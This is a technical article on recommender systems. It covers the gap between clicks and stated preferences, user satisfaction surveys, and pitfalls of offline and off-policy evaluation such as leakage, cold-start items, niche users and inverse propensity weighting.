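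Suppose impulse and usefulness each lead a session to trigger 0.3 further visits on average, but the impulse effect fades at a rate of 2 a day and the usefulness effect at 0.1. Immediately after the session, impulse accounts for 95% of the extra visit rate. Three days later, usefulness accounts for 94% of it. This difference in timing makes it possible to separate the two effects even though they are equal in total. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, maximum likelihood recovers both uniquely. The app can then rank items by usefulness alone, which in simulations gave users far more value than ranking by engagement.

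The method answers only part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Arrival times can separate an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but they can't show that the slow one is what the user values. The model would fit the data just as well with the two labels swapped. The modeller decides which label goes with which effect by assuming that β₁ is larger than β₂.

That assumption is plausible for clickbait but much less so for a compulsion that lasts for months, which the method would count as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. Their experiments can't test the assumption because the simulated users are built to follow it. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, since someone who watched one video and fixed a dripping tap may have got what they wanted and have no reason to return.

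### How far clicks and stated wishes diverge

People's stated preferences are what they say they want, and their revealed preferences are what their choices imply they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the two in an audit of the ranking on X, then called Twitter. According to *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which summarises the audit, political posts chosen to fit users' stated preferences left them more satisfied and with fewer negative emotions than those chosen by the engagement-based ranking. The engagement-based feed also contained more antisocial content.

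*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that turns each person's activity into a list of written interests. When 393 users rated 7,261 of these interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Of those they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without personal interest, and another 29% reflected a passing interest. By these figures, about one in twenty of all the entries rated came from viewing without interest. The system had already removed entries with little support in a person's history, so the share may well have been higher before this filtering.

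Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of logs from a mobile news app that asks people to choose the categories that interest them. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked most was one of their stated interests. When Park compared each user's clicks with somebody else's list of interests, the figure was still 62%. Many people choose the same popular categories, so much of the agreement would arise by chance.

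A stricter measure, the Jaccard overlap, compares each user's stated interests with their three most-clicked categories. It divides the number of categories in both sets by the number in at least one. If a user names five interests and two of their top three categories are among them, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists. Among users with at least five clicks it was 0.30, so part of the low score comes from users with fewer than five.

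Park doesn't treat the gap as a failure of either record. About 65% of clicks came from headline modules, where breaking news can draw people to subjects they wouldn't list as interests. People who clicked from category pages had given their favourite category more weight in their profiles than people who clicked from headlines, as expected if opening a category page is a more deliberate choice. The app stores only the latest version of each profile, so some users may also have changed their listed interests to match what they had been reading.

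Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each person had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Each then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but engaged with those sources no more than with low-quality ones.

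In interviews, participants also built a news feed for an imaginary person. These feeds matched a ranking by total engagement less closely than randomly ordered feeds did. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had brought a lot of similar content. Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people explain such gaps, so they excluded four people who showed none. The study therefore can't show how common the gaps are.

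### Evidence of regret and harm

The difference between what people click and what they want matters more if people end up worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy afterward, and some were happier. These experiments measure the effect of a whole service, so they don't show whether its recommender caused the result.

Measuring individual sessions comes closer to capturing what users want. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) tries to predict which visits people will regret, using phone context and, for most participants, smartwatch data. It covers 12 apps, chosen because earlier studies had linked scrolling through feeds to regret and a sense of meaninglessness. The study had only 21 participants, mostly undergraduates, but a platform could use this kind of record to detect when its engagement figures are misleading.

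In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, p is a property of the content, which the platform chooses, and shouldn't be read as a personal weakness that a psychologist could measure. *ADHD symptoms and problematic digital media use in emerging adults* (2026) studied 111 young people, 84% of them women, and tested whether three deficits could explain the link between ADHD and problematic use: weak impulse control, sensitivity to reward, and difficulty judging time. People with more symptoms were more prone to problematic social media use, but none of the three deficits accounted for this, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Cognitive deficits underlying ADHD do not explain the link*. A study of this size could miss a weak link. Still, a platform shouldn't assume that a diagnosis or an impulse-control test would identify the users whose clicks mislead it most.

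### Asking viewers whether they were satisfied

A platform can collect the missing information by asking users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou. In a line at the bottom of the player, the app asks viewers whether they are satisfied with the video, and they can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving it. The app shows the survey on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a response, so Kuaishou collects at most about one response per 10,000 views.

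In ordinary training, the clicks and watch times from the other 9,999 views would outweigh that answer. Kuaishou's system, EASQ, therefore uses survey answers to train two added parts, leaving the main model's weights unchanged. One is a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA module, beside the main model's lower layers. The other is a group of subnetworks that predicts survey answers from the combined output of the module and those layers. The main model trains on behaviour and uses the module's output, but this training doesn't change the module's weights.

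Another training term carries the survey's influence into the final ranking. It takes a video x⁺ that got a better survey answer than another video x⁻, and adds the loss

−log σ(0.1 · [log(y⁺/s⁺) − log(y⁻/s⁻)])

where σ is the same function as in the two-tower model, y is the main model's output for each video, and s is the output of the survey network. This loss adjusts only the main model. It falls when the main model raises its output for the better-rated video relative to the other, with the survey network's outputs as the reference point. The app ranks videos by the main model's output, so the survey network is needed only during training.

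Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the app:

| Change against the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

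Satisfaction and watch time rose together, so in this case the company didn't have to choose between them. The rise in watch time doesn't show that viewers benefited, since under the two-selves model longer sessions can leave them better or worse off. The survey results are better evidence of a benefit, but a seven-day test can't show whether the improvement lasts.

The results also depend on who answers. The survey appears only after a viewer has watched seven seconds or half the video, so it misses many of the people who disliked a video enough to skip it at once. Those who see the survey may also differ in their willingness to reply. Suppose half of viewers are satisfied, and 2% of satisfied viewers answer but only 1% of dissatisfied ones do. Two-thirds of the answers will then be "satisfied". Some researchers correct for this with propensity weights, which in this case are based on the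 estimated probability that a viewer replies. The weights work if recorded features explain who replies, but they fail in this example because viewers who look identical in the data reply at different rates depending on whether they enjoyed the video. An A/B test is less affected by this problem if the new ranking doesn't change who answers.

Timing is another difficulty, because Li and colleagues deliberately measure the immediate experience of a video. A viewer who has already watched for longer than intended may honestly tap "satisfied" and regret the whole evening an hour later. Li and colleagues also validate the survey by showing that viewers engage more than usual with videos that satisfy them. This correlation shows that the answers aren't random, but the survey is useful because answers and behaviour sometimes disagree, and the correlation can't show which is right when they do.

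### Letting people write down what they want

Other platforms let users describe their interests in their own words. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta announced controls on 13 October 2026 that let Facebook users do this and give feedback in the same way. Recommendations can change during the same session, and Meta says it combines the instructions with its existing signals.

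Guo and colleagues explain how Meta's written interests work on Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests from a person's recent activity, and the system checks each proposal against the items that person engaged with. Users can remove entries or add their own. The system stores these edits separately from the interests it inferred and gives them priority until the user changes them.

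An interest that a user adds has little effect unless the rest of the recommender uses it, because a ranker trained on past behaviour has no evidence for it. Meta's system therefore searches for matching videos, raises their scores, and can reserve a few places near the top for them. It also tracks recent exposure to keep one interest from dominating the feed. On Instagram, users received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just added. In a randomised experiment, removing all of these features lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points. The search for matching videos accounted for 13.7 of these points, although that share depends on the order in which Guo and colleagues removed the features.

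Users liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched an interest they had declared and 9.90% of their other recommendations. However, they spent 10% less time on the matching videos and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip them within three seconds. A ranker would therefore show fewer of these videos if it maximised watch time and more if it maximised likes. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the matching videos may simply have been of lower quality or aimed at newer interests. An independent model also classified about 13% of the matches as off topic.

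### When an instruction and a later click conflict

If someone removes gossip from their interests and later clicks a gossip video, the system has to weigh the two actions. If it treats the removal as one signal among many, enough clicks will cancel it. In the two-selves model, this would defeat the purpose of removing the topic, since the person may have done so because they expected to keep clicking on it.

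Trattner argues that a removal or a pause should hold for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. The app can adapt a milder "show less" request to later behaviour, provided it explains this. Removing a topic from recommendations also shouldn't unfollow accounts or hide the topic from search. A team can test these promises by checking whether a removed topic comes back early, and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency against a suitable baseline. In a test of the first kind, Guo and colleagues found that suppressed interests reappeared 11.8% less often with a filter that also demoted similar content than with the existing filter, so suppressed topics had evidently been getting through even though the system gives users' edits priority.

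People change their minds, so a permanent instruction can go out of date. On Threads, another of Meta's apps, written requests expire after three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that this lets people follow a live event without permanently changing their feed. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log where users can edit their past instructions and make each one stronger or weaker. If someone keeps clicking on a topic they removed, the app could ask whether they want it back. Until they answer, the app can use those clicks to help rank the topics they still allow.

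### Why a stated preference can also be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about clicks also applies to statements, because answering a survey is behaviour with its own decision process. A person may answer in a hurry, describe who they would like to be, or give the answer that sounds respectable. Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for an imaginary person partly to reduce the tendency to give respectable answers. The drawback is that what people consider good for a fictional student activist may not be what they want on their own phones.

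People can also report only what they know about themselves. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (2025) tested how well 135 participants recognised dark patterns, the deceptive design tricks found on social media, and found that recognition was low overall. Someone who hasn't noticed a trick can't say how much it affected their choices. People can't ask for a kind of music they have never heard either, so a recommender that uses only stated interests may never introduce them to it. The news readers in Park's study named their main interests fairly well but left out much of what they read, and some of that reading was probably worthwhile.

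Milli and colleagues warned that following stated preferences could also reinforce echo chambers on X. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants built feeds about as politically varied as the engagement ranking, because many of them valued hearing from different sides. That result is only mildly reassuring, since the study had 20 participants and used a pool of 15 posts chosen for its political mix.

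When users' clicks conflict with their stated interests, a team can ask a sample of users about specific videos they clicked, both during viewing and the next day. If people are still glad they watched videos outside their stated interests, the list of interests is probably too narrow. If they were satisfied while watching but regret it the next day, the recommender is probably giving those clicks too much weight.

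## Testing on new users, new items and minority tastes

Engineers usually test a model offline before any user sees it. They hide part of the click log, train the model on the rest, and check whether it can predict the hidden part. The usual score is Recall@10, the share of hidden items that appear among the model's first ten recommendations. If a test hides one item for each of 1,000 users and the model's top ten includes the hidden item for 80 of them, Recall@10 is 0.08.

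Regular users and established items account for most logged clicks, so they dominate a model's average test score. To measure how well the model works for other users and items, engineers have to choose carefully which clicks to hide from it and then score each group separately.

### Dividing the log by time

The most common test of models that predict a person's next choice from earlier ones hides each person's last interaction and trains the model on the rest. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found this "leave-one-out" method in 77.3% of 75 conference papers from 2022 to 2024. Because people's last interactions fall on different dates, the model can train on data from after the interaction it has to predict. If Anna last used a shop in March and Ben kept buying until June, the model learns from Ben's purchases in April and May before it predicts what Anna bought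 in March. It could even recommend her a product that didn't exist in March.

This is leakage, meaning that information from after the moment of prediction reaches the model. In *SplitLight*, Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues (2026) found that leave-one-out caused leakage in 89% of the test cases from Diginetica, a log of online shopping. Every test user also had a history in the training data, no test item was new, and the training and test periods overlapped almost completely.

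A global time split prevents this by setting one cutoff date for all users. The model trains on interactions before the cutoff and predicts those after it. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues tried several versions on 320 model configurations. In their standard test, the model predicts every later interaction in turn, given everything the user did before it. They chose this test because live systems work this way between retrainings. They then measured how closely the model rankings from tests that need less computation matched those from the standard test, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Predicting one random interaction after the cutoff scored 0.91, predicting the last one 0.83, and leave-one-out 0.71.

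Predicting the first interaction after the cutoff scored only 0.62. The cutoff usually falls while a user is away, so the first interaction after it tends to start a new visit. In a log from a music service, the median gap before that interaction was four days, compared with 14 seconds between interactions in general.

Splitting the data by time leaves fewer users to test on. When the last 10% of interactions formed the test set, it included between 10% and 44% of users, depending on the dataset. The test period can also be unrealistically long. In MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings, the last 10% of ratings span more than two years, or 76% of the whole period, and no company would go that long without updating its model.

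The cutoff has to apply to everything engineers compute from the log. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) lists popularity counts, learned item descriptions and activity filters among the things to fit on training data alone. If engineers count popularity over the whole log, a new item enters the test with a feature that already reflects its future success.

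Recommenders built on language models can have leakage that a cutoff in the log won't prevent, because the language model may have seen the test data during its own training. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites evidence that LLaMA and OpenAI models have memorised MovieLens-1M. To test the effect of such exposure, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, gave a language model extra training on a mixture that included a tenth of the test dataset. One recommender built on it then ranked films better (0.782 against 0.738, where 0.5 is chance), but it ranked books worse when they repeated the procedure with a book dataset (0.746 against 0.821). Because the effect can go either way, researchers can't correct for it afterwards. They can avoid the problem by using test data from after the language model's training.

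### Holding out whole users and items

Many researchers delete the new items that a time split produces because their models cannot score them. Volodkevich and colleagues put them back into a test on Amazon beauty products, where they made up 22% of cases. The model's NDCG@10 fell from 0.0348 to 0.0280. This measure is like Recall@10 but gives more credit for ranking the right item higher.

Researchers often remove other cases before they split the log into training and test sets, by dropping every user and item with fewer than a set number of interactions. Winter (2025), in *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, tried several thresholds on five datasets and found that this pruning could leave as few as 2% of the original users. Traditional algorithms scored better after pruning, but most of this advantage disappeared when the test set included all users. Pruning the whole log also uses information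 from the test period, because an item launched just before that period stays in the data only if enough people choose it later.

The threshold is usually arbitrary. Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025), in *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, found 65 papers that mentioned such filtering, and none explained the number it used. They looked for a natural boundary by keeping only a few of an item's training interactions, retraining the model, and counting how often it recommended the item. The count rose most steeply at 6 to 15 interactions, depending on the model and dataset. For users, recommendation quality rose most steeply at 4 to 12 interactions. Items don't stop being new at a single point, so it makes sense to report results separately for items with no interactions, a handful, and more than about 15.

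If too few new items appear after the cutoff, engineers can simulate them by hiding existing items from training. *Keeping the Index Open* (2026) removes every interaction with 742 of a dataset's 3,706 items from training, then tests whether a model can rank those items for the right people. It also tests a simple baseline that learns nothing from clicks and picks the items whose text is most similar to that of the last item the user chose. Recall@20 was 0.172 for the full system and 0.058 for the baseline, compared with 0.027 expected from random guessing. If a trained model can't beat text matching on new items, training on clicks hasn't helped it recommend them.

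This version of the test has two weaknesses. The 742 items competed only with one another, but in a real app they would also compete with established items. They were also a random sample of an old catalogue, and newly launched items may differ from it, for example by following a new fashion. Engineers can hold out users in the same way, by removing all of some users' interactions from the training data and then giving the model only the first few.

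### Scoring each group

An evaluation should report each group's score with the number of test cases and a 95% confidence interval. If a model finds the right item in 4 of 1,000 cases, its recall is 0.4%, but the interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.0%. A second model that found it in 7 cases would not be clearly better.

Even that interval is too narrow if a few users or items account for many of the cases. A common remedy, the bootstrap, draws whole users at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores gives the interval. For new items, drawing whole items is better because one hit video can supply half the clicks. Averaging within each user first also keeps the most active users from dominating the score.

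Recall measures only ranking. Many systems also use the predicted probabilities themselves, so these need to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Suppose a model predicts a 5% click rate for everybody. Regular users, who account for 90% of exposures, click 5.5% of the time, and new users click 0.5% of the time. The overall click rate is 5%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but its predictions for new users are ten times too high. Comparing the average prediction with the click rate in each group would reveal the error. This comparison requires a record of what people saw but did not click, which public collections of reviews lack.

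### Ten models on new users and new items

Generative recommenders, which generate the next item's identifier piece by piece, often start from a language model. Many researchers therefore expected them to cope well with new items, since a language model can use the title of an item that nobody has clicked. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* by rerunning eight generative models and two older ones, SASRec and GRU4Rec, under the same conditions on toy reviews from Amazon, short videos from MicroLens, and games from Steam.

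They first removed users and items with fewer than five interactions, then put the rest in order of time and trained on the first 90%. An item counted as new if it first appeared after that point. For new users, they kept a random 10% of people out of training altogether and gave the model between one and ten of each person's past interactions. These are the Recall@10 scores of six of the models on Amazon-Toys:

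| Model | Item identifier | Known users | New users | Known items | New items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec | Learned code | 0.0804 | 0.0602 | 0.0802 | 0.0043 |
| DiffGRM | Learned code | 0.0818 | 0.0595 | 0.0827 | 0.0022 |
| TIGER | Learned code | 0.0714 | 0.0528 | 0.0712 | 0.0031 |
| TID | Title | 0.0414 | 0.0335 | 0.0416 | 0.0312 |
| P5 | Arbitrary number | 0.0430 | 0.0322 | 0.0431 | 0.0000 |
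| SASRec | Arbitrary number | 0.0672 | 0.0418 | 0.0675 | 0.0012 |

OneRec, the Kuaishou system, lost a quarter of its recall with new users and 95% with new items. TID, which identifies items by their titles, lost only a quarter of its recall with new items. Its recall was about half of OneRec's on known items but seven times as high on new ones.

The definitions make both tests easier than real life. The "new" users had at least one past interaction, so the test doesn't cover someone who has just installed the app. The filter kept only new items that collected at least five interactions within the last tenth of the log, which excludes items that gain interactions slowly. Amazon-Toys had only 133 new items, compared with 11,791 known ones. In the table of new-user results, two models not shown here, GRU4Rec and RID, each have identical scores on two different datasets, which looks like a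 copying error.

The drop in recall on new items is too large and consistent to come from such problems. OneRec's recall fell from 0.0844 to 0.0078 on MicroLens and from 0.0834 to 0.0069 on Steam. Titles helped less on these two datasets than on Amazon-Toys. TID kept 26% of its recall on MicroLens and 45% on Steam, compared with 75% on Amazon-Toys. Perhaps the title of a short video gives a model less information than the name of a toy does.

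Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, found the same collapse with a stricter test that moved the cutoff forward through each of seven datasets. TIGER's Recall@20 stayed below 0.001 on new items but was as high as 0.40 on known items. They explain this by the way TIGER codes items, as short sequences of tokens that similar items partly share. The model sometimes retrieved a new item when all its tokens had appeared in training, but did poorly when a token or a combination of tokens was unfamiliar.

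Zhang, Xin and colleagues then varied one thing at a time. When they ran TIGER on four sizes of the same language model, the bigger versions did better with known items, new items and new users, but the performance gap between known and new items stayed large.

The choice of identifier mattered much more. If a new item is identified by an arbitrary number, the model has never learned to produce that number, so recall collapses. When TIGER used titles instead, it did far better on new items but worse on everything else, probably because many titles share words and the model confuses them. OPQ, another way of making codes, encodes separate parts of an item's description independently, so an error in one token does less damage to the others. It improved TIGER's results on new items without hurting the rest. But DiffGRM also uses OPQ codes, and on Amazon-Toys it did worse on new items than TIGER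 with its usual codes, so OPQ alone isn't enough. More recently, *Rethinking Semantic ID Construction for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that codes computed from item text by a fixed rule beat TIGER's on held-out items in every dataset tested.

Reinforcement learning didn't improve recall on new items. OneRec's recall fell from 0.0045 to 0.0043 and TIGER's from 0.0031 to 0.0029, though with 133 new items, differences this small could be chance. The rewards came from the training data, which contained no new items, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

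### How an average hides the collapse

An overall score combines the groups in proportion to their share of the test cases. If s is the share of cases with new items, then

overall recall = (1 − s) × recall on known items + s × recall on new items

Suppose new items make up 2% of cases. OneRec's overall recall on Amazon-Toys would be 0.98 × 0.0802 + 0.02 × 0.0043 = 0.0787. Recall is about 95% lower on new items than on known ones, but this would reduce the overall figure by less than 2%. A 2% improvement on known items would offset that drop, so someone tracking only overall recall would see no change.

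A team that compares only average scores would pick OneRec for almost any catalogue, even one where new items matter a great deal to the business. With the figures in the table, the title-based TID would beat OneRec overall only if new items made up more than 59% of cases.

An app's share of new items isn't fixed either. Peng and colleagues found shares from 25% to 95% across their datasets. The 95% was for Amazon beauty products, for which Volodkevich and colleagues, who split the timeline differently and filtered the data first, found 22%. In a commercial log, the share also depends on how often the old recommender showed new items. If it rarely did, few test cases will involve them, and the average score will reflect failures on new items even less.

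### People with unusual tastes

A person can have a long history and still get poor recommendations because few others share their tastes. Besbes models this case with an app that shows two items per visit. Everyone likes popular items about equally. A small fraction p of people love niche items, which are worth (1 − p)/p to them and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. Each person picks whichever item appeals more at the time, or neither.

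Suppose 5% of people are niche fans, so a niche item is worth 19 to them, and a popular item is worth 1 to everybody. On a single visit, the model's formulas give these results:

| | Two popular items | One popular, one niche |
|---|---|---|
| Fans: chance of a click | 84% | Almost 100% |
| Fans: average value | 1.9 | 19.0 |
| Others: chance of a click | 84% | 76% |
| Others: average value | 1.9 | 1.4 |
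| Everyone: chance of a click | 84% | 77% |
| Everyone: average value | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Adding the niche item multiplies the value fans get by ten, but their click rate can only rise from 84% to 100%. The small loss of clicks among everyone else outweighs that increase. Besbes proves that, however heavily the app weights future visits, showing only popular items gets the most clicks once the niche group is small enough. When the app weights future visits heavily and the niche group is very small, starting with one item of each kind and dropping niche items for people who don't choose them lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises the value to users by 53.4%.

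The size of that gain depends on the assumption that rarer tastes are stronger. If niche items in the example were worth 3 to fans instead of 19, the mixed page would lower average value on that visit from 1.9 to 1.5. Whether the mixed page helps therefore depends on how strongly fans like niche items, which clicks don't measure.

Studies of real data find that people with less popular tastes get worse predictions. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) sorted users of Last.fm, MovieLens and MyAnimeList into three groups by how much they favoured popular items. With both algorithms it tested, the group least drawn to popular items had the largest prediction errors on all three datasets. A lack of data is unlikely to explain this, because *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems*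 (2022) found the lowest accuracy in the same kind of group, even though its members tended to have the longest histories.

A single figure for all users outside the mainstream can still hide differences among them. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) found that one subgroup of non-mainstream Last.fm listeners received more accurate recommendations than mainstream listeners, while another received the least accurate of all. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes people who read obscure books on popular themes from those who prefer niche themes. Readers who chose both obscure books and niche themes received the recommendations most skewed towards popular books.

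To test a recommender on users with minority tastes, an engineer can use the definition in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025). An item's popularity is the number of people who interacted with it, and a user's taste score is the average popularity of the items in their history. Users below the median count as niche. This rule makes half of all users niche, so testing narrower bands, such as the lowest tenth, is more likely to show who is badly served. The scores should use data from the training period only. There is no independent record of who is mainstream, as *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out, so it is worth checking whether the result holds under a different definition, such as one based on themes.

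### When the old recommender decides the right answer

All these tests take their correct answers from the log, so the old recommender's choices affect the scores. If a new model recommends a film that a user would have loved but never saw in the app, the test counts the recommendation as a miss. A low score on new items can mean that the model poorly predicts who will like them, or that it would have offered them to a different and possibly better audience than the old system did.

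Users with minority tastes can be impossible to identify from the log. In Besbes's model, an app that shows only popular items never identifies the niche fans. Everyone's history contains only popular items, so a taste score would classify the fans as mainstream, and the test would find no gap in accuracy.

A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because simple rules and memorisation can produce one. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) used a global time split to compare a simple rule with trained models, and the rule had the highest Recall@10 on five of six datasets. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (2026) sorts test cases by whether a model could solve them by memorising which item tends to follow which. Generative models did better on cases that required more than this memorisation,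 while models that use arbitrary item numbers did better on the rest. But much of the generative models' apparent generalisation came from memorising patterns among the tokens in item codes.

Group-level tests are still useful for finding failures. When OneRec's recall drops from 0.0802 to 0.0043, an engineer has good reason to investigate before launch. If the score for new items later rises to 0.03, the model has gotten better at predicting which new items people clicked when the old system showed them. Random recommendations can remove the old system's choices from the test, but people will still click on misleading thumbnails.

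## Checking predictions with randomised recommendations

A team that has built a new recommender can run an A/B test to measure how many clicks it gets, but each test takes time and may give some users a worse service. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the number of clicks from the log of a different recommender. It works best when the old recommender made some of its choices at random, because a log of only its top-ranked items has no information about how users respond to the others.

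### Inserting random items into a feed

KuaiRand, the public log from Kuaishou, comes from an experiment of this kind. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company drew a pool of 7,583 videos after filtering out advertisements and other spam. Each time the recommender produced a list for a selected user, there was a fixed probability that the app would replace a random video in the list with a random one from the pool, without telling the user. The published data cover 1,186,059 of these replacements and 27,285 users in April and May 2022. Earlier datasets were smaller or less detailed. In one from Yahoo, 5,400 people rated ten random items each. Open Bandit has millions of random exposures but only 80 items and no user identifiers.

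Random insertion shows people items that the ordinary recommender would not have shown them. For the 12,472 users in the KuaiRand audit by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary recommendations covered 5,494 of the pool's videos and random insertions covered 7,274. But the pool is a tiny part of a catalogue with tens of millions of videos, and we can't tell from the log how people would respond to random videos from outside the pool.

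People like random videos less than ordinary recommendations, as the audit's average watch ratios showed (0.133 against 0.336). If an app replaced 1% of its recommendations with random ones, the average would fall to about 0.334, a loss of 0.6%. That is roughly as large as Kuaishou's gain in watch time from its satisfaction survey. *Epsilon non-Greedy* (Sani, Hosseini and Rabiee, 2023) attributes the scarcity of random data to this kind of harm to user satisfaction and revenue. Kuaishou keeps its insertion rate secret, but *ConAlign* describes a permanent version of the experiment in which random videos make up a negligible share of the feed.

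A large pool also means that few random recommendations match what a new policy would have shown. If the policy picked one video from KuaiRand's pool for each request, a random video would have a 1 in 7,583 chance of being the same one, so only about 156 of the 1.19 million insertions would match the policy's choice.

Companies can get more matches by randomising among fewer items. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a randomised policy that samples from the candidate assets with known probabilities on a small fraction of traffic. *ACT* (2025) proposes picking two items at random from those that earlier stages nominated and showing them in prominent positions. A team can then check which of the two a new scoring formula would rank higher. Randomising two items is less disruptive than shuffling the whole page, but it provides no information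 about items that the earlier stages rejected.

### Giving rare choices more weight

Suppose an app has room for one recommendation and chooses between two items. On each visit it shows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After 1,000 visits, the log contains these counts:

| | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 20% |

A has more than four times as many clicks as B, but the app had only a one-in-ten chance of showing B on each visit. Each click on B therefore counts as ten when estimating how many clicks the app would have received by always showing B. This gives an estimated 20 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.20 clicks per impression. The same calculation for A gives 90 × (1/0.9) / 1,000 = 0.10.

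This method is called inverse propensity weighting. Write x for the user and situation, a for the item shown, and r for the response, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Let p(a|x) be the item's propensity under the logging policy, and π(a|x) the probability that the new policy would show it. With n exposures in the log, the estimate is

V = (1/n) Σ w·r, where w = π(a|x) / p(a|x)

To see why it works, write q(a, x) for the true probability of a click, and average one term of the sum over the items that the logging policy might have shown:

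Σ p(a|x) · [π(a|x) / p(a|x)] · q(a, x) = Σ π(a|x) · q(a, x), summing over items a

The propensities cancel, which leaves the expected click rate under the new policy. This requires the logging policy to have had some chance of making every choice that the new policy would make, a condition called overlap. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) points out that a team can guarantee overlap by keeping every propensity above a small minimum. The estimate covers only immediate clicks, and measuring effects on later habits requires long-term experiments.

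Logged propensities also help when a feature is missing. In the earlier football example, a model without the data identifying fans overestimated football's appeal. Dividing each click by its propensity, 0.9 for fans and 0.1 for other people, gives the correct click rate of 16% for showing football to everybody. The engineer needs the propensity recorded for each exposure but doesn't need to know who the fans are.

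### When the log has too few showings

B's click rate of 20% has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, so the evidence that B beats A is fairly strong. If the app had shown B only 10 times and received 2 clicks, the estimate would still be 20%, but the standard error would be about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 51%, which includes A's 10%.

If the app never showed B, the formula can't give a valid estimate for B. It still returns 0 because there are no clicks on B to add up, and a script that doesn't check for this will report that 0 as a real estimate.

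Engineers often limit the largest weights so that a few rare exposures can't dominate the result. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, do this by raising any propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.2, each click on B would count five times instead of ten, and B's estimate would drop to 0.10, the same as A's. Strehl and colleagues prove that, when the propensities are accurate, a floor can make the expected estimate too low but never too high. Policies that favour rarely shown items will therefore look worse than they are, and new items and minority tastes are the most likely to be underrated.

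Old logs often lack propensities, so Strehl and colleagues estimate them from how often the system showed each item in similar situations. Their method can work even if the system never chose at random. If it always showed A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and both days had the same number of visits, the log resembles one in which each visit had an even chance of either item. This assumes that visitors on the two days are alike, which would be doubtful for Friday and Saturday. Errors in small propensities also matter a great deal. If the true value is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, every click on that item counts twice as much as it should.

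More data can make the estimate less precise. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* gives a case in which discarding one old policy's log improved precision. An old policy that rarely made the same recommendations as the new one contributes a few exposures with very large weights, which can add more noise than information.

### Reducing the noise

The number of times that B appears in the log is partly luck. Suppose the app had shown B 120 times and received 24 clicks. B's click rate would still be 20%, but the formula would give 24 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.24. The self-normalised estimate avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of exposures:

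V = Σ w·r / Σ w

In this case, it gives 240 / 1,200 = 0.20. It has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

Another remedy subtracts a constant β from every response before weighting and adds it back at the end:

V = β + (1/n) Σ w·(r − β)

Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, in large logs, self-normalisation behaves like this formula with β set to the new policy's true click rate. The noise is lowest when β equals the covariance of w and w·r divided by the variance of w, which often differs from that click rate. For B in the example, both values are 0.20, so switching methods does not reduce the noise.

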